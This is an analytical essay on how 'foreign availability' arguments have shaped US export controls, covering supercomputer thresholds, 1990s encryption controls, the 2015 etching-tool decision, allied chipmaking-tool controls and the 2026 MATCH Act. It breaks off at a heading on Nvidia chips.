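The industry's argument about clusters was better than the Itanium forecast. A limit on single machines could not stop a buyer from linking many small ones. In May 1999 Commerce's advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, later confirmed this. In December 2000 GAO itself concluded that clustering made the controls ineffective, and it criticized the Clinton administration for not telling Congress that clusters had already passed the new thresholds.

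It was less certain how well a cluster could replace a single powerful machine. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to do tasks by hand, such as scheduling hundreds of separate problems and moving data. In October 2001 a Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from US firms. It concluded that foreign use of clusters did not justify decontrolling every class of powerful computer, though other Defense officials disagreed. The State Department told GAO that clusters could do the same work as single machines in the vast majority of applications, and that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving to them.

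When GAO criticized the 2002 change, Commerce responded by quoting GAO's own finding from 2000. GAO replied that buyers who used clusters still lost speed and had to put in extra effort, and that a higher threshold would remove those drawbacks. Both positions can be true, because a control that cannot keep a buyer from getting a capability may still delay them. But without the security assessment that section 1211 required, officials could not tell whether the delay justified the burden on exporters.

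The old thresholds also soon covered ordinary products. By October 1999, single chips from AMD and Motorola ran at 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS, above the level at which exporters had to notify Commerce. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the 1996 limits had stayed in place, officials would have been reviewing sales of office computers. This is a strong reason to raise thresholds regularly, but not to set a limit of 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, about sixteen times the power of a fast desktop two years later. Only clusters could justify that figure, and the Bush administration had merely told Congress that it would study their effect.

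Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, had proposed a way to keep up with the market without relying on forecasts. Every six months, Commerce would determine which American chips had entered mass production in the previous 180 days, and set the threshold at a multiple of one chip's performance. A company would also have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 units of a new computer at home before exporting it freely to tier 3 countries. Experts who spoke to GAO doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and one official objected that the method ignored national security.

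### A new measure in 2006

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was out of date, because the rating depended mainly on a chip's clock speed. Section 1211 nevertheless set its levels in MTOPS. Clinton recommended repealing the section in January 2001, but the House rejected repeal by 217 to 207 in May 2003.

The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee developed the replacement, called adjusted peak performance. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar members, who accepted it unanimously in December 2005, and Commerce adopted it in April 2006. The committee also drafted the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), which explains the calculation. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the clock speed by the number of 64-bit arithmetic results per cycle and by a weight. The weight is 0.9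 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once and come closer to their peak speed in practice, and 0.3 for all others. The rating is the sum over all processors, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of weighted operations per second).

An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 billion cycles per second, with two results per cycle, has a rating of 0.00156. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of them has a rating of about 1.6, more than twice the new tier 3 threshold of 0.75. If a buyer instead links 256 ordinary four-processor servers through Ethernet, the standard office network, the number of processors is the same but the rating is that of a single server, 0.00624. This is because exporters add up the processors in a cluster only if a specially designed network connects them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had treated clusters the same way under MTOPS, so the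 new measure left this gap open and concentrated the controls on special-order machines, which are easier to track than ordinary servers.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the Bush administration had again not fully answered the three questions in section 1211. Officials could not document why they had chosen a threshold of 0.75 over other levels. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions, and 28 of them could now go to countries such as China without a licence or conditions.

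Officials had relied partly on the TOP500 list to judge what was available worldwide. Machines' owners and makers report their own results to the list, and GAO could not confirm that the government had verified them. Commerce replied that the list's organizers checked entries at random and that its figures agreed with Defense Department tests. The list was better evidence than the Itanium forecast because it covered machines that already existed. But 305 of the 500 were in the United States, and a list of installed machines does not show which ones a Chinese buyer could have bought from a foreign supplier.

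## Encryption in the 1990s: counting foreign products

While computer makers argued over MTOPS, software companies fought a separate set of controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The software companies could point to many more foreign suppliers than the computer makers could. By 1999 researchers working with the industry had counted 805 foreign encryption products, and in January 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the controls. But the researchers had examined few of the products they counted. The government had tested 28 foreign products and kept most of its findings secret.

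### Weapons rules for software

The United States restricted encryption exports because strong encryption would stop its intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed most of these exports as munitions, under the rules for weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were developing, since a company had to show a product to the government before exporting it.

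The weapons rules were harder on exporters than the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. The State Department could refuse a licence on very general grounds, it had no deadline, and no court could review its decision. The law required Commerce, but not the State Department, to consider foreign availability, so a software company with proof of a foreign rival had no right to a ruling on that evidence.

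The strength of an encryption product depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of an attacker who has to try them all. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, which allows 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every 40-bit key in about 15 days. The same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every DES key.

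In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, the trade body for personal computer software, won easier export rules for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. The easier rules also covered products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. Banks and US-controlled companies abroad could usually get stronger products, but the government refused to license DES for most other foreign buyers.

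### Three counts from one survey

Officials had argued that the controls cost US companies no sales because there were no foreign products to buy. In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association commissioned a survey to answer them, and Stephen Walker (1993) presented the results to a House subcommittee that October. Walker had spent 22 years in the Defense Department, partly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. By then he ran Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a security company that could not freely export some of its own products. He testified for both TIS and the association.

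The researchers collected product literature, trade articles and industry guides, asked for information on the internet, and phoned vendors to clear up technical details. They found 264 foreign products from 21 countries, 86 of them from Britain. Of the 264, 123 (47%) used DES. TIS also ordered programs from suppliers in Israel, Britain, Denmark, Germany and Russia, all of which shipped within days. Walker called the DES programs first-rate.

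These purchases showed that a company in Maryland could buy foreign DES software, but they did not prove his inference that buyers elsewhere could too. Commerce and NSA later suggested that some governments might allow such sales only because the buyer was in a friendly country. The distributors were better evidence of wide supply, since one British firm had them in 13 countries, including Bahrain and Yugoslavia.

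In July 1993 a government representative told a federal advisory board that availability alone was not enough and that officials needed to know how foreign products had affected the market. Walker objected that in similar cases Commerce asked only for proof that foreign products existed. He was right that the legal test did not depend on market share, but it required foreign products of comparable quality in sufficient quantity.

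TIS kept the survey going. It had found 450 foreign products by the time of its briefings to the National Research Council's committee in December 1994 and July 1995. By December 1997 it had found 656, from 29 countries. A team at George Washington University then updated the list. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them (21%) used algorithms with longer keys than DES, which was no longer strong by then. Americans for Computer Privacy, a computer industry lobbying group, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, a security software company.

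The team spent three weeks on the update, mostly searching the web. It described the 149 additional products as new to the market since 1997, but it could not tell from this kind of search whether a product was new or had been missed by earlier searches. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the team discovered five products from a single company. Part of the increase therefore reflects the growth of the web, which made existing products easier to find.

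Some individual companies are more persuasive evidence than the total. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks software that could add 128-bit encryption to the 40-bit export versions of American browsers. In 1998 a working group of a Commerce advisory committee, which included industry members, credited Brokat with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, so the US control had helped a foreign rival enter a business much larger than encryption. Computer makers had only predicted this kind of backfill. TIS created a foreign supplier itself. It found no customer willing to accept a 40-bit version of its email program, so its British office hired British scientists to write one with DES.

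### What the government found

In late 1994 the President's national security adviser ordered a study of the encryption market. The Commerce Department and NSA released a censored version in January 1996. Banisar (1996) posted the study's summary online in *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* for EPIC, a privacy group that was suing for the full text.

NSA bought 28 products from 22 foreign producers in 10 countries, finding some of them through the TIS list. Of these, 21 supposedly used DES, and the other seven used the makers' own algorithms. The government withheld as secret the next passage of the summary, on what NSA learned about the products. In its press release, the Commerce Department said only that some were less secure than advertised. It added that customers could not judge the strength of encryption, so a weak foreign product labeled as DES could still take sales from an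 American one.

The published parts contained evidence for both sides. NSA confirmed that many foreign companies, mostly in Western Europe, sold separate security programs. But Commerce found that all word processors, spreadsheets and databases with built-in encryption came from the United States. Commerce also asked contacts in 31 countries about the effect of the controls. Those in 14 countries thought the controls limited American market share, and those in seven saw little or no effect.

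Commerce had less success in measuring lost sales. It sent questionnaires to 206 software vendors and other interested parties. Of the 71 it got back, 36 came from encryption software makers. Most companies could not or would not estimate what the controls cost them. Only one gave specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale after US officials had refused a licence. But refusals are a poor measure of lost sales, because many companies had never applied for a licence. Some sold weaker versions abroad, and many small security firms sold only in the United States.

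The National Research Council committee did no better. It could say only that the controls affected a market worth between several hundred million and many tens of billions of dollars a year, a range it thought too wide to be of much use for making policy.

### The dispute over quality

A list of products shows that foreign companies offered encryption, but not that it worked. TIS had brochures for more than 800 foreign and American products, but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. The National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious flaws in the products. One British program accepted a single-letter key. A Danish one used DES but limited the characters users could type, so many users would end up with a key of less than 40 bits. An Israeli one came with a vendor-supplied "super-password". The committee expected proper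 testing to reveal more flaws.

It found no reason to think that American security programs were better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who had opened protected files from four of eight popular US programs in under two hours. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the National Research Council recommended allowing DES exports and gradually relaxing, but not abolishing, the other controls.

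Two years later the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), which ran export controls at Commerce, took a much firmer line. *Encryption*, a chapter of its 1998 report on foreign policy controls, states that "on the whole, American encryption is superior". The bureau also claimed that the joint study had found reports of widespread foreign availability to be inaccurate. The study's published summary doesn't support such a broad conclusion, since NSA had confirmed a significant number of foreign security products. The secret passages may support it, but exporters couldn't check them.

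In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe (1998) complained that the censored analysis was hard to rebut. Wolfe taught computer security in New Zealand and wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He answered with examples of strong foreign algorithms, such as IDEA, which two researchers developed in 1990 and a Swiss company owned. It had a 128-bit key, and specialists had studied it closely without finding a practical way to break it. This was good evidence that cryptographers outside the United States could match American ones, but weaker evidence about finished products, because a program can use a strong algorithm and still handle its keys badly.

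Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average. They based this partly on products that Network Associates' laboratory had obtained over the years, but published no test results. Outsiders therefore could not verify either side's claims about average quality. The average was also the wrong thing to measure, because a foreign army or criminal group needs only one good program. Flaws in some of NSA's 28 products did not show that all of them were bad.

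### Why one good program is enough

A foreign chipmaker has to manufacture every processor it sells, so its chips can be as good as American ones but too scarce to defeat an export control. Software doesn't have this limit because, as the National Research Council pointed out, anyone can copy a program at low cost without losing quality and send it across a border by telephone line. A foreign encryption program of comparable quality was therefore available in sufficient quantity once it went on sale, which made the exporters' claim much stronger for encryption than for computers.

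The size of the count was almost irrelevant, because published tests of one good foreign program would have helped the industry's case more than a list of 805 products. The list also mixed software with hardware, and the committee thought governments could control encryption hardware about as well as traditional munitions.

The ease of copying software also undermined the controls, even without foreign suppliers. Pretty Good Privacy, a popular American encryption program, spread around the world over the internet despite the controls. Its spread shows poor controllability, but it is evidence of foreign availability only in that the program used the IDEA cipher, which programmers abroad could also use.

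Whether a foreign product was an adequate substitute depended on what officials wanted the control to do. If they wanted to keep strong encryption from a determined adversary, a separate foreign program was an adequate substitute, and major powers already had their own systems. But the control also served to slow ordinary use of encryption, so that the NSA could still read most of the traffic it collected. The important products for that purpose were word processors, email programs and browsers with built-in encryption, because few people install a separate program. The committee accepted that US controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, since very few foreign vendors offered integrated products, but it could not separate this effect from users' lack of interest in security. The industry was therefore right in 1996 about determined buyers, but its case was much weaker for ordinary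 users.

The case for controlling integrated products became weaker in March 1998, when the American company Netscape published the source code of its browser after removing the encryption, the part that the United States controlled. Twelve developers in Australia and Britain formed a group to add 128-bit encryption, and according to Wolfe a first version was ready in 15 hours. Versions for Windows soon followed.

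That December, to limit foreign supply, the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to close a loophole that had let them export mass-market encryption software of any strength without review. Governments could now review such exports if the key was longer than 64 bits, but they could still approve them, and the agreement did not affect copies already in circulation.

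### The PROTECT bill

When President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's list to Commerce's in late 1996, his executive order exempted these products from the foreign availability provisions of the 1979 act. Exporters therefore did not gain the right to claim foreign availability that they might have expected from the move. Clinton reasoned that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not discuss the facts in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to act on them.

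In April 1999, six senators led by John McCain tried to restore a foreign availability test with the U.S. Senate's *Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act* (1999). According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), the record of a hearing that June, the bill would have immediately lifted export controls on products with keys of up to 64 bits and allowed exports of 128-bit products to a broad group of buyers. It would also have let companies export stronger encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available.

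A board of government and private-sector members would have decided whether that condition was met. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to approve its findings, and courts could have reviewed the decision. William Reinsch, the under secretary who had defended the 1996 computer decision, called the board "unworkable". He argued that the bill's broad definitions left it too much freedom, and that the Secretary would have to keep overruling it on security grounds. He also objected to judicial review and to putting availability above other considerations.

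Reinsch had a point about the definitions. A test based on strength alone could have counted the Danish program as equal to any other DES product, even though many of its users would have had much weaker keys. But the administration offered no better way to examine the evidence. It wanted to keep a system that let officials consider foreign products without explaining their findings.

The George Washington University count came out on the day of the hearing and had an immediate effect. Senator John Kerry, who had been cautious about relaxing the controls, told the committee that he had changed his mind and read out the figures of 805 products, 167 of them strong. He took them from a *New York Times* article that named the lobbying group behind the survey and noted that the researchers had no evidence of how much people abroad used encryption. The committee approved the bill without amendment,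 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, but Congress never passed it. A similar House bill had 257 co-sponsors. Five House committees approved versions of it, some of them contradictory, according to the Service's *Encryption Technology*.

### Why the controls fell in 2000

In September 1999, before Congress acted, the administration announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length, with some exceptions, after a single technical review. It published the rules in January 2000.

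Foreign availability was one reason for the new policy. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* (2000) acknowledged the continued development of foreign products and described the policy as a response to the international market. The bureau no longer claimed that American encryption was superior. But the executive order remained in force, and the bureau did not make a formal finding of foreign availability. Foreign DES products had been on sale since at least 1993, so their existence alone cannot explain why the administration waited until 1999.

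The growth of electronic commerce fits the timing better. Reinsch told the Senate that the number of internet host computers rose from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million in January 1999. In 1998 the administration had already allowed exports of strong encryption to banks, health organisations and online merchants in about 45 countries. It chose these buyers because they handled sensitive data and the banks had a record of cooperating with police, not because they could buy the same encryption from a foreign company.

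The administration had also lost its main alternative, key escrow, in which a third party holds a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. From the end of 1996, it had let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with a key recovery feature. Forty companies had submitted plans by late 1997, but industry told the bureau that there was no market for the feature. Among foreign competitors, Cybernetica in Estonia advertised products with "no backdoors", and Utimaco in Germany promised that its customers would never have to deposit their keys. Foreign availability thus contributed indirectly, because buyers who disliked key recovery could buy from foreign companies instead. Then in July 1998, a custom-built machine costing $210,000 found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, which made the 56-bit products that companies could export look inadequate.

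Privacy groups and the courts also put pressure on the government. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In April 1996 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and treated source code as speech under the First Amendment. A final ruling against the government on that ground might have forced it to stop controlling published code, even if no foreign company sold anything similar.

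The published record does not allow a precise ranking of these causes. Foreign products made the controls hard to defend, but electronic commerce and the failure of key escrow probably did more to determine when the government relaxed them. The surviving controls also suggest this, because after 2000 the government still reviewed sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern, the buyers best able to find a good foreign program and copy it.

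## Chipmaking tools: the 2015 etching decision and rival suppliers since 2022

The encryption controls fell without a formal finding of foreign availability, but makers of chipmaking tools obtained one fifteen years later. In February 2015 the Commerce Department found that China could get certain etching tools from a Chinese supplier, and in 2016 the United States removed them from its control list. Since October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed much wider controls on chipmaking tools, American toolmakers have also warned about backfill, in which Dutch and Japanese rivals take the sales that US firms must give up. That claim is harder to judge because the Dutch and Japanese governments can control those sales too.

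### What etching tools do

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool then removes the material that the coating leaves exposed. In plasma etching, the tool feeds gas into a vacuum chamber and uses radio waves to turn it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. An electric field pulls these particles straight down onto the wafer, where they strike the exposed material and react with it. They cut downwards and barely sideways, so they can make narrow trenches with vertical walls. Liquid chemicals also etch sideways under the coating, which ruins very small features. Engineers call this kind of plasma etching anisotropic, because it cuts mainly in one direction, and dry, because it uses gas instead of liquid.

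The US control covered tools designed for features of 65 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less that etched evenly across the wafer. American companies needed a licence to send one to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the government cared about these tools because they help to make flash memory, transistors and microwave chips, which go into radars and satellite links as well as phone networks. The limit was old by 2014, since Intel had started selling 65-nanometre processors around 2006 and was moving to 14 nanometres.

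### SEMI's claim and the February 2015 finding

On July 16, 2014, SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, filed a claim under Part 768 that Chinese firms were making comparable etching tools in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. BIS found enough evidence to justify a review and opened one on September 8. According to SEMI's account in Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015), it was the first such review in more than twenty years.

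The public had until September 23 to comment. BIS asked for the names and models of the Chinese tools, figures for their production and export, any test results, and estimates of what the control cost US companies. Fifteen days was little time to collect this evidence, especially for anyone who had not already worked on the claim with SEMI.

Besides reviewing the submission, BIS consulted other agencies and exporters. In China, its staff visited a company that made etching tools meeting the control's specifications and a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other firms) that was using a Chinese tool. Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn signed a positive finding on February 4, 2015, and the government published it on February 9. The review had taken about five months, one more than Part 768 allows.

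These visits were better evidence than anything Commerce had gathered for the 2002 computer threshold. But the notice published in the Federal Register (2015) contains almost nothing readers can check. It states that the Chinese tools met the legal criteria, but it does not name the supplier or include a production figure, a test result or an estimate of how many tools the Chinese military needed.

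SEMI credited Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) with helping to validate its claim that Chinese etching tools were as good as the controlled ones. AMEC is a Shanghai company founded in 2004 by a team that included veterans of the American toolmaker Applied Materials. It was helping American competitors sell more freely in its home market, but it may have valued an official American statement that Chinese tools were as good. Because SEMI and AMEC wanted the same answer, the visits were the main independent check. A visit can show that a tool exists and works in one factory, but it is weak evidence of how many the maker can supply.

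### Relief that went further than the evidence

The US control implemented an entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the State Department to propose that the members delete the entry. In the meantime, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), published that May, let exporters use a licence exception for civilian buyers. The exception covered the tools as well as the software and technical knowledge for developing and producing them. SEMI's claim had concerned finished tools, and BIS published no separate evidence that China already had equivalent know-how.

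The 41 Wassenaar members agreed in December 2015 to delete the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) attributes their decision to the foreign availability finding. The US list changed on September 20, 2016, 26 months after SEMI filed.

Deleting the whole entry was a questionable remedy. The control had no upper limit, so it covered every etching tool from a basic 65-nanometre model to the best that Applied Materials and its American rival Lam Research could build. A Chinese tool that met the minimum specification was evidence against controlling similar American tools, but much weaker evidence against controlling the best ones. Wassenaar members could have narrowed the control instead, as they had for lithography machines a year earlier, when they moved one of the limits from 95 to 45 nanometres and kept the more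 advanced machines under control.

### The finding in hindsight

BIS was probably right about the quality of Chinese etching tools at 65 nanometres. A foundry was already using one, and AMEC later supplied etching tools for much more advanced production lines, including some at Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker.

It is more doubtful that AMEC could supply enough tools. Its total revenue in 2016 was about 610 million yuan, or $90 million, and only part of that came from etching. At a few million dollars a tool, it sold perhaps a few dozen etching machines a year. Part 768 measures sufficient quantity by military need, and this output may have been enough for China's military, because radars and satellites need few chips compared with phones. It could not have replaced American supply to the Chinese chip industry as a whole. BIS would have had difficulty reaching the same finding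 if it had already held its 2023 view that military and commercial demand in China are hard to separate.

The notice also contains nothing on whether the Chinese tools depended on American parts, a dependence that would have weakened the claim. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the supply of American parts to Chinese toolmakers. When companies objected, BIS replied that keeping China from developing its own tools was critical to its controls on advanced chip factories. That policy makes sense only if Chinese toolmakers still needed some foreign parts in 2022, in which case they very likely needed them in 2015 too.

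AMEC grew quickly after the finding, with revenue rising from about 1.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 4.7 billion in 2022 and 9.1 billion ($1.3 billion) in 2024. About four-fifths of the 2024 total came from etching. Another Chinese company, Naura, also sells etching tools. By industry estimates, two American firms, Lam and Applied Materials, still sold more than 60% of the world's dry etching tools in 2020, and Tokyo Electron of Japan sold about a quarter. Neither American company reports its etching sales in China separately, so their share there is less certain.

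AMEC would probably have grown without the October 2022 controls, though more slowly. Exporters can cite it as a supplier that controls helped to create, since its revenue almost doubled in the two years after they were introduced, but its revenue had nearly tripled in the four years before. China's national chip fund was a large shareholder, and American measures against Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in 2019 and 2020 had already given Chinese factories a reason to buy local tools.

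Free access to American tools after 2015 did not prevent this growth either. At most, that access may have delayed the growth by letting Chinese factories keep buying from Lam and Applied Materials. The United States gave up the chance to review sales of its best etching tools in the years before 2022, while Chinese factories were moving to more advanced chips.

### How controls reached etching tools again

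Unlike the old 65-nanometre limit, the controls of October 2022 were meant to keep China from making advanced chips, which BIS defined as logic chips of roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and better, and the denser kinds of memory. An etching tool could still go to a factory making older chips, but supplying the same tool to one making advanced chips now required a licence. A year later BIS put some etching tools back on the control list itself, in the paragraph that Wassenaar members had emptied in 2015. The new entry covered tools with specific abilities, such as cutting very small holes more than thirty times as deep as they are wide, an ability that makers of advanced memory need.

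BIS did not formally withdraw the 2015 finding. It did not have to, because the finding concerned tools that met the old specification, and a Chinese machine that can etch 65-nanometre features cannot necessarily etch holes of that depth.

Toolmakers made several more specific claims about foreign supply in their comments on the 2022 rule, and some of them were right. One company wrote that an entry for machines that deposit very thin cobalt layers also covered machines used for more than a decade to make 65-nanometre chips, and that these were available outside the United States. BIS agreed that the entry did not achieve its purpose and removed it. BIS also narrowed the wording of another entry after a company pointed out that it covered a tungsten process in use for more than twenty years. It rejected a similar request about a third kind of machine without giving a reason.

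These comments worked because they showed that a control caught equipment it was not meant for, which engineers at BIS could verify from the technical description. BIS responded differently to the broader claim that foreign tools would make its list ineffective. It said it had reorganized the list, so the earlier comments generally no longer applied, and it invited new evidence. It did not publish an assessment of foreign supply for any type of tool.

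One company argued that the less advanced tools on the list, and the parts for making them, were already widely available in China, so controlling them would fail even if every ally joined in. BIS replied that it prioritized working with allies. This did not address the company's argument, because an agreement with Japan does not restrict tools made in Shanghai.

### Dutch and Japanese rivals

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands, the other two leading suppliers, had no matching controls. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies Lam and Applied Materials in etching and in depositing thin layers. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, where no American company makes comparable machines.

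American officials spent the following months negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, and the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking tool to its control list that July, including three types of etching tool. From September, the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print fine features by passing deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The Dutch government had withheld a licence for ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, since 2019. Both countries' new controls took effect within a year of the American rule, which is quick for export control diplomacy, since changes made through Wassenaar need consensus among members that include Russia.

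The allied controls still left gaps. Japan and the Netherlands mainly controlled specific listed machines, while the United States also controlled unlisted machines bound for factories that make advanced chips. The United States also restricted what its citizens could do for such factories, which affected engineers who install and repair tools. One company complained to BIS that no ally had imposed similar limits on its own citizens. In response, BIS eased the rule for Americans working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. This reduced the harm to those workers but did not make allied governments any stricter.

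Washington could also act without the allies' agreement. Foreign products normally escape US controls if American parts make up only a small share of their value. In October 2023 BIS reduced that share to zero for one class of lithography machine, so that any American content would bring it under US rules unless the exporting country had its own equivalent control. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over many other foreign tools made with American technology, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. The gaps remained partly because BIS chose to ask allies to close them before using that power.

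### What the sales figures show

The toolmakers' sales to China rose after the controls took effect. Applied Materials reported sales there of about $7.3 billion in its 2022 fiscal year and $10.1 billion in 2024. Lam's rose from about $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion over the same period, and China accounted for 42% of its revenue in 2024. ASML's more than tripled, from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. Tokyo Electron got about 44% of its revenue from China in the year to March 2024.

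These figures are weak evidence of backfill. ASML had the largest increase, but it could not have taken lithography sales from the American companies, which do not make lithography machines. All four companies benefited because Chinese factories were buying heavily to make older types of chip, which the controls mostly did not restrict, and some were stocking up before further restrictions. The figures don't rule out backfill, because they do not show what Lam and Applied Materials would have sold without the controls, but they make it hard to argue that the 2022 rules shut American toolmakers out of China.

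A better measure would be individual orders that an American company had to refuse and a rival then filled. Companies know about such orders and could give BIS the details in confidence, though computer exporters had no examples to offer in 1998.

### The toolmakers' strongest case

The toolmakers' argument is clearest when a Chinese factory that makes advanced memory wants an ordinary etching tool that is on no country's export control list. Lam needs a US licence to sell it, which BIS will probably refuse. Tokyo Electron may be able to sell a comparable tool if Japanese law restricts sales based only on the tool, not on the factory buying it. The factory would then lose little, but Lam would lose the sale and years of income from spare parts and repairs. Lam might also lose later orders, because engineers tune their production process to a particular tool and are reluctant to switch. It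 would then have less money for research, and Tokyo Electron would have more.

This claim is stronger than most of those that computer makers made between 1999 and 2002, because Tokyo Electron already makes tools of similar quality and sells to China. Exporters would still have to show that it has enough spare capacity to replace the American tools. That is plausible for many types of tool, because Tokyo Electron is one of the world's largest toolmakers.

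The United States can also respond to foreign availability without lifting its own controls, because Japan and the Netherlands are allies whose governments can stop the same sales. The 1977 duty to negotiate is based on this possibility, and the 2023 agreement shows that such talks can work. Evidence that Tokyo Electron is replacing Lam therefore supports wider Japanese controls as much as looser American ones.

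This reply has limits. Talks take time, and American companies lose sales while they continue. An ally also bears costs of its own, and the request to the Netherlands is especially one-sided because the United States is asking ASML to give up sales that no American company competes for. Above all, agreements with allies cannot remove supply from China itself. Tighter allied controls on etching tools give Chinese factories more reason to buy from AMEC and Naura. Allied agreement helps most with controls on tools that China cannot yet make, with lithography the clearest example, and least with the kind of tool that SEMI's claim covered in 2014.

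### The MATCH bill

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allied suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions on tool exports to Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, BIS would have to extend its authority to all their tools built with American technology, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Those tools would then no longer count as coming from a non-US source under Part 768, so they could not support a claim of foreign availability.

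Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the bill's first version would also have banned exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. Lawmakers reportedly dropped one type of etching tool, which both Lam and Tokyo Electron make, from the bill within two weeks of its introduction, after industry lobbying. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) describes the bill's target as equipment that China cannot yet reliably produce for itself. That is the right target if the aim is to avoid controls that Chinese suppliers would defeat.

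The bill's supporters have adopted the toolmakers' complaint. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the bill would "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. When a company cites backfill to argue for looser rules at home, Congress may therefore use the same evidence to restrict the company's competitors.

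The Dutch government objects to the bill's method, calling its reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in ASML sales was at risk. Negotiators have since softened the rules on repairs. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, well below China's share two years earlier.

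On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, but five days later the outcome was uncertain again. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, as IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it, and the European Union's trade commissioner had said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

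An administration can now change the tool controls by itself, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the act would make them almost impossible to change. AMEC and other Chinese toolmakers are likely to close some of the remaining gaps. They already dominated the exhibition floor at the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *US MATCH Act tightens chip tool controls*. If the act passes, an exporter with evidence as good as SEMI's might have to persuade Congress to amend the law.

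## Nvidia's H20 and H200: the Huawei argument in 2025 and 2026

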